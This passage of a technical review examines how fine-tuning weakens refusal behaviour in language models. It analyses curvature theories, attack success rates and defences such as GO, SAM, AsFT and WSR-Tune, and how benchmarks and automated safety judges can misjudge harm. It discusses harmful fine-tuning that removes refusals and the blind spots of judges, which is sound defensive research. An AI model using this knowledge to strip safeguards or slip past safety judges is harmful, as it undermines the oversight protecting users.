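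The headline formula also counts the curvature twice. It gives the loss as λγ²t⁴ up to a constant, but γ already includes the curvature through F^½, and the appendix derives γ²t⁴ without the λ. In the example λ is 100, so the extra factor would raise the loss at t = 0.1 from 0.00125 to 0.125. The headline formula would be correct if γ measured displacement without the curvature weighting, which is how the paper's informal summary describes it.

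The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable at most in runs that meet the condition, and they haven't shown that any real run does. They have no measured value of γ because calculating Hg required too much compute.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Developers mostly use the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If the first gradient is (1, 0.01), Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount. An overlap that was negligible in the gradient is then substantial in the update, so refusals could weaken from the first step without any bending.

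### What Springer and colleagues measured

Their experiments used two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights, and gave every resulting model the 520 AdvBench requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Training data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
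|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
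| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA's harmfulness rating did not change when it was fine-tuned with LoRA on summaries or mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on mathematics seriously damaged Qwen's safety, whereas Cao and colleagues found it mostly harmless in larger models. Qwen's learning rate was twice LLaMA's, which may partly explain the damage.

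To connect these ratings to the theory, Springer and colleagues define an overlap score. They use random projection to compress each weight matrix's update to a vector u of 4,096 numbers, compress a Fisher matrix in the same way to get F, and calculate uᵀFu. Apart from a factor of two, this is the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. The score worked fairly well in full fine-tuning, where the two bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful one and the three benign datasets scored much lower.

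The overlap score did not clearly distinguish the selected Alpaca examples from benign data, even though full fine-tuning on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70. Earlier researchers had chosen these examples because their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of topics in Alpaca may explain the failure. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness on any of the data. They suspect that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, so a Fisher matrix from the original model no longer describes the changed one.

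The Alpaca failure is only one miss in seven, but it matters because the theory is supposed to explain this kind of case. The selected Alpaca examples are the only ones in the paper's "seemingly benign" group with ordinary helpful answers. The paper also puts the two bad-advice datasets in that group, though dangerous medical advice is not benign.

The score has other limits as a warning system. It can be calculated only after the model has been fine-tuned, when a developer could test its refusals directly. Springer and colleagues also don't divide it by the squared length of the update, so a high score may mean only that the weights moved a long way. They rated models only after fine-tuning, not during it, so their experiments don't test whether safety loss grows as t⁴.

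### Later measurements

The closest thing to a reply is *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites the theory and reports new estimates of Fisher matrices. In the paper's baseline model, a single direction per module accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This supports the first part of the condition.

They also found that extra training on 10,000 refusals made the refusal curvature about a hundred times lower in most layers. This fits the theory less well, because Springer and colleagues describe alignment as concentrated in sharply curved directions. In the toy model, firmer refusals make the Fisher matrix flatter, which could explain the lower curvature.

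Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the curvature in one module of the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning breaks refusals by sharpening this part of the model again, but weaker refusals could equally have caused the sharpening. They calculated the curvature from the gradient of a fixed refusal text, and that gradient grows as the text becomes less likely. In the toy model, lowering the probability of refusing from 99% to 96.6% raises such an estimate more than elevenfold. Weaker refusals wouldn't explain, however, why the curvature in the middle layers fell at the same time.

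They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is little evidence of where the damage is, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so the copied activations carry the effects of every earlier layer. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports more widespread damage in guard models, which screen text for other AI systems. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the internal signals that separate harmful from harmless text shifted throughout roughly the last third of the layers.

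An experiment by Guo and colleagues bears directly on whether a small initial overlap is enough to keep a model safe. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Reducing the overlap helped, but most of the damage remained, as Springer and colleagues would predict. However, the gradients of these examples may not be at right angles to the sensitive subspace, so direct overlap could account for the remaining damage.

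The training also damaged the model's general ability. Training on 100 random examples cut its score on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA and 100 examples, the exam score hardly changed and the attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4%.

Safety may not have a separate subspace at all. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost safety, cites a finding that updates for safety and for capability are not linearly separable. This agrees with the pruning experiments, in which removing the weights most important for refusals also ruined general ability. If safety and capability overlap that much, useful training will often disturb refusals directly, even without curvature effects.

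Measurements during training could decide between direct overlap and bending. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B step by step as it trained on Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. The weights drifted steadily in directions associated with harmful behaviour, and most of the loss of safety came after considerable drift had built up. Both explanations are consistent with that delay, because a safety score can stay flat while margins shrink. But early in training, doubling the training time should double the distance moved within the sensitive subspace under direct overlap, and quadruple it under bending.

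## Training methods that make safety harder to disturb

Developers can limit the damage that weight changes do to refusals in two ways. They can train the original model so that its refusals tolerate larger changes, or they can constrain later fine-tuning so that the model stays close to the original.

### Training on noisy copies of the weights

The smoothing certificate starts from a model's average score under weight noise, and its radius grows with the noise scale, so training a model to perform well under noise should enlarge it. Chen and colleagues do this with a procedure they call the GO (Gaussian-augmented) optimizer. For each training example, GO does the following:

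1. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights.
2. It calculates the loss, and the gradient of the loss, at the noisy weights.
3. It removes the noise and applies the gradient to the original weights.

Over many steps this minimises the average loss of the noisy copies. For small noise, that average is approximately

loss(θ) + ½σ² × (the sum of the loss's curvatures in all d directions)

so GO gives up a little performance at θ to reach a flatter place. Suppose a model could settle in either of two valleys. One has a loss of 1.0 at the bottom and a curvature of 100, and the other has a loss of 1.1 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training prefers the first. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss in the first valley and 0.005 in the second, so GO prefers the second.

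Chen and colleagues tested GO on their 127-million-weight GPT-2, training it from scratch on web text with σ = 0.01. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of three versions on that text after 40,000 training steps, and again after noise or fine-tuning on C4. The second row is for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method.

| Training method | No change | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Noise, σ = 0.035 | C4, length 1.1 | C4, length 3.9 |
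|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.13 | 7.41 | 4.90 | 8.53 |
| SAM | 3.08 | 3.12 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 8.26 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 6.69 |

At the largest noise, the ordinary model's loss of 7.41 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,650, so its predictions were almost useless. GO's loss of 3.52 corresponds to a perplexity of 34, up from 22 before the noise. Oddly, GO had no advantage at σ = 0.01, the noise scale it trained with, and helped only under stronger noise.

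In a separate, longer run of 300,000 steps, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca. The ordinary model's loss on the original text rose from 2.94 to 3.49, and the GO model's rose from 2.97 to 3.37. The final losses differ by 0.12, much less than under heavy noise. Both models learned the Alpaca data at nearly the same rate, so GO didn't protect the old ability by preventing new learning.

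These numbers are language-modelling losses and don't measure safety. A small model trained only on web text has no refusals to lose, so it remains an open question whether GO would preserve a chat model's refusals.

GO could still enlarge a proven guarantee, because it raises the smoothed safety score from which the bound is calculated. If a chat model with seven billion weights kept a smoothed score of 0.9 at σ = 0.035, the bound would guarantee a smoothed score of at least 0.5 within a radius of 0.045, nearly twelve times the 0.0038 in Chen and colleagues' safety example. Their fine-tuning run on harmful data moved the weights by 0.071, which is still outside that radius.

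GO's wider basin could also be partly an effect of weight scale. Where normalisation layers let weights grow without changing the outputs, training under a fixed amount of noise favours larger weights, because the same noise disturbs them less. A fair comparison would therefore measure the noise relative to the magnitude of each layer's weights.

### Training against a worst-case step

SAM looks for weights where even the worst nearby change does little harm. It aims to minimise

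the maximum of loss(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the true maximum at every training step would take too long, so SAM approximates it. It calculates the gradient, takes a step of length ρ in that direction, calculates a second gradient there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. This takes two passes through the network instead of one, so SAM used twice as much computation as GO for the same number of steps in Chen and colleagues' test.

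SAM's approximation can miss the worst direction. For example, if the loss is ½x² + 50y², the gradient at x = 1, y = 0 points along x, and a step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.105. A step of the same length along y would raise it by 0.5, but SAM would miss this because it follows the gradient. "Worst-case" therefore describes SAM's goal, and the method gives no guarantee about directions it doesn't test.

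In the GPT-2 test, SAM was much less robust to strong noise than GO, but it forgot less after short fine-tuning updates. After fine-tuning on C4, mathematics and code, the SAM model had the lower loss on the original text for updates up to a length of about 1.7, while GO was better for the longest updates. So a model that withstands noise better doesn't always forget less in fine-tuning, as the dropout version of the small GPT-2 also showed.

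To make safety behaviour harder to disturb, a developer would also have to apply SAM to a loss on refusals of harmful requests. When applied to web text, SAM searches for weight changes that damage the prediction of web text, and these may have little to do with the changes that weaken refusals. Any improvement in safety would still have to be shown by measurement.

### Refining refusals without gradients

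In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to chat models that already refuse. Their method uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates how to change the weights from losses alone, without calculating a gradient. It draws a random direction v, measures the loss a short distance β either side of the current weights, and estimates the gradient as

[(loss(θ + βv) − loss(θ − βv)) / 2β] × v

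If the loss is 2.4 on one side and 2.0 on the other, the method moves the weights towards the second. Averaged over many random directions, the estimate equals the gradient of the average loss over noisy copies, which GO also follows. But a single estimate is very noisy. For a linear loss, its squared error is on average about d times the squared slope, whereas GO's estimate would be exact.

Since zeroth-order training converges slowly, Liu and colleagues use it only as a finishing stage. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct 100 steps each of ordinary safety training on 800 examples, then ten zeroth-order steps. For Llama-3, the first stage took 1,147 seconds. The second took 152 seconds and needed a third as much memory as the first.

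The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3 in percent, according to the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and the search for refusal phrases, in that order.

| Change to the model | Original model | After 100 ordinary steps | After ten more zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 / 8.3 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 5.7 / 7.3 | 6.7 / 5.7 / 7.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 / 18.3 / 22.8 | 9.0 / 8.3 / 13.7 | 6.7 / 5.7 / 8.3 |
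| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 / 37.0 / 41.3 | 14.7 / 25.0 / 31.7 | 14.0 / 19.7 / 33.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7 / 22.3 / 28.3 | 12.0 / 10.7 / 14.7 | 12.0 / 10.7 / 14.7 |

Most of the safety improvement came from ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps helped after 4-bit rounding but made no difference under weight noise, even though the method trains against weight noise. For Qwen2, the gains after rounding were between 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points, and the changes under weight noise were smaller.

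Chance could explain much of the pattern. The ten steps barely changed Llama-3, whose perplexity moved from 9.4069 to 9.4067. Rounding can magnify such tiny changes, because a weight close to the boundary between two permitted values may round to the other one. The rounded model then differs noticeably from the earlier one, for better or worse. The improvement from 9.0% to 6.7% is also a difference of only seven prompts out of 300.

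A second experiment gives some support to this explanation. Liu and colleagues restricted the zeroth-order steps to four layers and compared three ways of choosing them. The three versions had identical attack success rates before rounding. After 4-bit rounding, the rates measured by the HarmBench classifier were 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%, compared with 9.0% before any zeroth-order steps. The best method picks the layers where noise and rounding do most harm, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it finds the right ones. But the differences could also come from which weights happened to cross a rounding boundary. Repeated runs with different random directions would help show whether they do.

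In one control, ten zeroth-order steps gave lower average attack success rates than ten extra steps of ordinary training, so additional training alone doesn't explain the result.

The paper also offers a proof that one zeroth-order step shrinks the expected robustness gap if ordinary training has fully converged and the step is small enough. The robustness gap is the average loss of the noisy copies minus the loss of the model itself. However, if the loss is symmetric around the converged weights, the two measured losses are equal, so the estimated gradient is zero and the step does nothing. The proof also assumes that the estimate's random error has a bound that falls to zero as β shrinks, which is false even for a linear loss.

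The theorem doesn't give a certified radius. The measured scores under weight noise didn't improve, so there is no sign that these steps would enlarge the smoothing certificate. Liu and colleagues tested noise and rounding but not fine-tuning, so they measured improvements only against undirected changes.

### What a limit on the update guarantees

The second family of methods restricts the fine-tuning itself. The simplest of these methods caps the length of any update at a chosen limit ε. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on how much safety a model can lose under this limit and how much of the new task it can fail to learn.

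They measure both with average negative log-likelihoods. The safety loss is low when the model gives high probability to a set of reference safe answers, and the task loss is low when it gives high probability to the answers in the fine-tuning data. The two bounds are

safety loss after ≤ safety loss before + L × ε

task loss after ≤ task loss before − ‖g‖²/(2M)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety loss for all weights within ε of the original, g is the gradient of the task loss at the original weights, and M limits how fast that gradient can change. The first bound holds because a short step can't change a smooth quantity by much. The second is how much a single well-chosen gradient step would improve the task loss, since the best update within the limit must do at least as well.

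The theorem's second bound is missing the condition ‖g‖/M ≤ ε. The proof takes a step of length ‖g‖/M, which has to fit within ε. Without this condition, the bound would imply an improvement even for ε = 0, where the weights can't change. When ε is smaller than ‖g‖/M, the same argument gives an improvement of at least ‖g‖ε − ½Mε².

Suppose ‖g‖ = 2, M = 10 and L = 3. With a limit of ε = 0.2, the whole step fits within the limit, the task loss must fall by at least 0.2, and the safety loss can rise by at most 0.6. With ε = 0.05, the task loss must fall by at least 0.0875, and the safety loss can rise by at most 0.15. A tighter limit therefore protects safety more but guarantees less improvement on the task.

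Despite the paper's title, this doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. Both results are upper limits on how bad the outcome can be, so they don't rule out an update that learns the whole task and loses no safety. Proving a fundamental trade-off would require a lower limit on the safety lost by any update that learns a given amount.

The safety bound would be a certificate if the value of L were known, but Chen, Shen and colleagues assume that L exists and don't measure it. By contrast, methods that project an update into a certified region first prove that every model in that region is acceptable.

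Even if L were known, we could infer little about the safety score from this result. If the average negative log-likelihood of the reference refusals is c, the average probability of giving exactly those refusals is at least e⁻ᶜ. For a twenty-token refusal with an average loss of 0.5 per token, c is 10 and the guaranteed probability is about 0.00005. The model may well refuse with different wording, but the bound doesn't include those refusals.

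Chen, Shen and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers mostly written by GPT-4, and treated this as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on code or other instructions, penalising the squared length of the update. Stronger penalties preserved more of what the model had learned from Orca but reduced what it learned from the new data. The experiments didn't test refusals, which may or may not behave the same way.

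Another restriction adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data and penalises the loss on them. This let the model learn more of the new task than the limit on length did. It worked best when the new prompts had little in common with the safety prompts, as with code, because the two sets of data then rarely paired similar questions with different answers.

### Anchoring to the alignment direction

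*AsFT* aims to penalise only dangerous directions of weight change, whereas a limit on length treats all directions alike. Its alignment direction is the difference in weights between a chat model and the base model it came from, which shows how instruction and safety training changed the model. Many publishers release both models. During fine-tuning, *AsFT* splits each update into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and adds the squared length of the second part to the loss.

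The method did well in tests by its developers, who fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA to sort news articles by topic. They used 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, and then measured how often the models answered new malicious instructions unsafely.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary | Unsafe answers, AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
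| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

When a fifth of the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2 gave 46.8% unsafe answers and AsFT gave 6.0%.

The explanation for these results is less convincing. The paper argues that harmful updates are dangerous because they are nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 (0 is a right angle and 1 is parallel). But two random directions in a space of seven billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so 0.0006 isn't unusually small. The paper compares this value with random directions that have a cosine of 0.0085, far larger than Gaussian directions in that space would have.

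If the alignment direction is a single direction, the penalty covers all but about 0.00004% of such an update's squared length. AsFT would then be practically the same as penalising the length of the whole update. This would also explain why, in another of the paper's experiments, penalising only the part along the alignment direction had no effect, since hardly any of the update lies there. A comparison with an ordinary length penalty would show whether the direction matters. (The printed formula can also mean a projection onto all the columns of each matrix of differences. For a square matrix with an inverse, that projection would leave nothing to penalise.)

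AsFT adds a penalty rather than a firm limit, so it improves measured behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the weights stay within any particular distance.

### Changing coordinates before freezing weights

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for safety did little to protect refusals. This may be because individual weights are the wrong things to freeze. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) propose WSR-Tune, which rewrites the weights in different coordinates and then freezes some of those coordinates.

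If a unit has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and every harmful request sends it an input along (0.6, 0.8), its output for those requests is proportional to 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Freezing w₁ alone doesn't protect that output, because changing w₂ still changes it. But we can also describe the weights using the coordinates a = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ and b = −0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂. Freezing a fixes the output for every harmful request, and training can still adjust b to learn something else.

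WSR-Tune does this for whole weight matrices:

1. It runs the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and records the inputs that reach each matrix.
2. It finds the directions in which those inputs vary most, using a singular value decomposition, and rewrites the matrix in the corresponding coordinates. The model's behaviour doesn't change.
3. It ranks the new coordinates by how strongly each affects the loss on refusals, and freezes the top 10% in each matrix.
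4. It fine-tunes the remaining coordinates as usual.

In a real model the protection is only partial, because a layer's inputs on harmful requests vary in many directions and change when fine-tuning alters the earlier layers.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on mathematics problems and compared WSR-Tune with eight earlier methods, including AsFT. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt, followed by accuracy on the mathematics task.

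| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% / 41.2% | 5.3% / 19.7% | 6.9% / 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% / 45.9% | 0.9% / 28.4% | 1.4% / 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% / 21.5% | 7.1% / 7.8% | 6.4% / 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% / 12.1% | 3.4% / 5.7% | 5.6% / 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% / 67.3% | 3.7% / 71.6% | 2.7% / 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% / 69.8% | 4.8% / 36.6% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

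WSR-Tune kept most of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning or exceeded it, and it reduced the attack success rate in every model, though only slightly in the last two. AsFT was often safer but lost much of the accuracy in five of the six models. In its own paper, AsFT raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the same kind of problem from 23.8% to 26.0%. The setups differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that AsFT's performance depends heavily on how strong its penalty is relative to the task.

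The change of coordinates reduced attack success modestly in one test and more in another. For Llama-2-7B, freezing important weights in the original coordinates lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. Using the new coordinates lowered the rate further to 6.9% but reduced accuracy by another 1.4 points. The second test started from a Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues describe as safety-tuned. There, freezing 10% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

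The share of frozen coordinates made little difference. Freezing 1% gave 6.8%, and freezing 20% gave 5.6%. This could mean that the method concentrates what matters for refusals into very few coordinates. But Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, and higher learning rates generally do more damage to refusals. A run at WSR-Tune's learning rate with nothing frozen would show how much the freezing itself achieves.

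The evidence for WSR-Tune comes from measuring behaviour after training on benign tasks, including medical and science questions. The method doesn't enlarge any proven guarantee. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the length of any update, so a certified radius stays the same, and the coordinates that aren't frozen can move any distance.

### Repairing a model after reasoning training

Some models need their refusals restored after further training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary chat version of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, with a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both versions share the same base model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe final answers to 39.0% of requests, the chat version to 3.9% and the reasoning version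 to 7.6%. The chat and reasoning versions differ in their training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between them.

A second comparison kept the weights fixed and switched written reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models, which can answer either way. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested. The rise was largest in the model with 1.7 billion weights, from 31.7% to 40.8%. In the model with eight billion, the rise from 18.3% to 20.0% was too small to be statistically significant. A developer who tests a model in one mode therefore can't assume the same safety score in the other.

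To restore safety, Latif and colleagues combine noisy copies with anchoring. At each step, their method creates 30 copies of the model with Gaussian noise in the weights and has a judge score the answers of each. The score rewards refusing harmful requests and helping with benign ones, and takes the written reasoning into account as well as the final answer. The method then moves the weights towards the copies that scored best and pulls them back towards the starting weights:

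θ_new = θ + αu − αλ(θ − θ_start)

Here u is the direction suggested by the scores, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. During training, the model receives a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so that some copies succeed and the method has something to learn from. The model does not receive this prompt during testing.

With only 30 different training prompts, the method reduced the rate of unsafe answers from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and largely preserved its accuracy in mathematics. The same AI judge scored both the training and test answers, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. Latif and colleagues leave open whether the gains would hold under an independent judge or on other models.

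Because the method pulls the weights back towards their starting values, they can't move further than G/λ from those values if u is never longer than G and αλ is below 1. At that distance, the pull cancels the largest possible push. With G = 1 and λ = 10, for example, the limit is 0.1. This limit on the weights doesn't certify safety without a proven Lipschitz constant for a smooth measure of safety. The method also repairs a model that has already changed, which doesn't show that the model's refusals would survive the next round of fine-tuning.

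### Defences under deliberate fine-tuning

Anchoring and freezing can protect a company that trains on data from untrusted customers, a situation *AsFT* tested by mixing harmful examples into the training data. But someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals will train it without either method.

Publishers of open-weight models therefore need defences that are already in the weights. Some methods widen the stable region, and others simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights so that it has less effect. *AsFT* describes two methods of the second kind, TAR and Booster. Such training prepares a model for the simulated attacks, but an attacker can use different ones.

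A defence's results also depend on the attacker's settings. *AsFT* reports that two defences based on adding safety examples worked only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range, the share of harmful answers rose rapidly. If a defence is tested at only one learning rate, that rate may be one that suits it.

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, searches for effective attack settings separately for each combination of model and attack. It applies the same attacks to ordinary open-weight models and to versions with built-in defences. It measures general ability as well as safety, since a model that can no longer write sensible answers isn't much use to an attacker. Triplet, which trains a model to keep its internal signals for harmful and harmless requests apart, was one of the strongest defences applied during safety training. Searching over settings finds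 stronger attacks than a single run does, but it can't rule out a still stronger attack that nobody has tried.

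## From test prompts to a claim about safety

Benchmark scores and certified scores both describe a model's answers to a fixed list of prompts, as rated by a particular judge. Users will send other prompts, and how well the score predicts the model's safety on those depends on how the list was chosen and how often the judge is wrong. The next update to the weights can also make the score out of date.

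### What 520 safe answers establish

If a model handles all 520 AdvBench requests safely, its safety score S is exactly 1. As long as the model always gives its most likely answer, this score has no statistical uncertainty, because S covers only the prompts on the list. Uncertainty arises when a developer generalises from S to other prompts.

Suppose the 520 requests are independent random draws from a larger population of harmful requests. A model that fails on a share q of that population answers all 520 safely with probability (1 − q)⁵²⁰. This is 5% when q is 0.57%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. (This is the Clopper-Pearson limit for zero failures.)

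Hoeffding's inequality gives a different limit. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − β,

true average ≤ measured average + √(log(1/β)/(2n))

It assumes nothing about how the scores vary within that range, and it also works for graded scores, such as a judge's rating of 0.7. But it allows for the most variable scores possible, half failures and half successes, so it is very loose for a model that almost never fails.

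| Prompts, all answered safely | Failure rate below (exact) | Failure rate below (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.07% |

The last row shows that bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million prompts with no failures, nearly 6,000 times as many as AdvBench contains. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would take 1.5 trillion prompts.

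The 0.6% figure applies only to blatantly harmful requests like those in AdvBench. Real users also send borderline requests and jailbreak prompts, which a model may refuse far less reliably, so the figure should not be read as the failure rate in use.

### The sample correction in update certificates

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to correct their certified regions for a finite sample of N examples. For a score between 0 and 1, they require

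measured average ≤ δ − √(log(1/β)/(2N))

where δ is again the worst acceptable average. With δ = 0.05, 95% confidence and 520 prompts, the correction is 5.4%, which is more than δ itself. No region would qualify, not even the single point θ with a perfect score. At least 600 flawless prompts are necessary before the method can certify anything, and with 10,000 prompts the measured failure rate can be up to 3.8%.

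The interval calculation either certifies a prompt for the whole region or does not. Because each result is pass or fail, a developer could use the exact limit instead, and 59 prompts, all certified, would then be enough.

The correction also requires the prompts to be independent random draws. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that testers therefore can't hand-pick prompts, for example by choosing only the hardest ones. The paper specifies examples held out from training. Strictly, the final check also needs examples that weren't used to find the region, because a region fitted to one set of prompts may do worse on new ones.

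### Drawing noise and prompts together

A smoothing certificate depends on two kinds of random draw, the noise in the weights and the prompt. Answers from one noisy copy of the model share the same weight noise, so they don't count as independent draws of that noise.

Suppose 10% of noisy copies comply with every request and the rest refuse every request. A researcher who tests one randomly chosen copy on 520 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. Treating these refusals as independent draws would put the smoothed failure rate below 0.6%, when it is 10%.

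This affects what the 100,000 samples in Chen and colleagues' certificate can prove. The largest possible radius, 3.9σ, assumes fresh noise for every sample. About the same number of answers could come from 192 noisy copies that each answer all 520 AdvBench requests. If every answer were safe, that would count as only 192 independent successes. The smoothed score would then be above 0.976 with 99% confidence, and the radius would be 2.0σ. With σ = 0.003, the radius falls from 0.012 to 0.006. If all 100,000 answers came from one copy, there would be no certificate.

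Reusing the prompts causes a similar problem. Testing 100,000 noisy copies on the same 520 requests gives a precise smoothed score for those requests, but the evidence about other requests is still limited to a sample of 520. A claim about new prompts and new noise requires drawing a new prompt and new noise for each test.

### Errors by the automated judge

All these limits treat the judge's verdicts as correct. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for an imperfect judge. If the judge flags a share T of unsafe answers and a share F of safe ones, then

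judged failure rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

People label a small set of answers to estimate T and F, and the judge marks a much larger set. The test then lowers the passing threshold to allow for uncertainty in both sets.

Suppose T is 0.9, F is 0.02 and the developer will accept a true failure rate of 5%. The judge would then flag 6.4% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. If the estimates come from 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers, and the judge marks 10,000 more, the model passes under the formula only if the judge flags fewer than 4.2% of them. A model typically needs a true failure rate of about 2.5% or less to pass. Nearly all of the allowance comes from uncertainty about F, so having people label more safe answers would help far more than having the judge mark more answers.

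Feng and colleagues say that their test limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model even with finite samples, but the formula is unreliable when people have labelled few unsafe answers. If a model fails 5% of the time, a hundred labelled answers contain about five failures. A judge that catches 60% of failures would catch all five about 8% of the time, and the formula would then set T to 1 and assign it no uncertainty.

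Judges make mistakes in both directions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five errors were safe answers that it marked as compliant. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful answers in a sample of 270. That is 9.6% of all the answers, though the paper reports it as the false negative rate. The other published figures imply about 195 unsafe answers, so the judge missed about 13% of those. It also flagged ten of about 75 safe answers, or about 13%.

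Results like these may not hold for the next model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, they were only slightly better than chance at judging adversarial attacks. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers that judges learned to recognise, and heavy weight noise can distort text too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a judge's error rates depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one AI agent can't be assumed to hold for another. A developer who measured T and F on the original model's answers would therefore need to check them again after an update.

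A smoothing certificate doesn't remove this problem, because the score it certifies depends on the judge. It guarantees how often the judge will mark answers safe after any small enough update, but those judgements may be wrong.

### Averages and single prompts

A high average safety score can hide a high failure rate in one category. On Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions, a score of 0.95 allows 16 failures, and all 16 could be among the 30 instructions in a single category.

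Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study one prompt at a time. They fix the weights and the prompt, let the model sample its answers at random, and bound the probability p of a harmful answer. Repeated sampling with the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit on p. But when no sample is harmful, the lower limit is zero, so they calculate a better one:

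1. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.
2. They extend the branches that are fairly probable and whose internal signals resemble those of harmful answers.
3. When the judge marks a partial answer as harmful, they add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.

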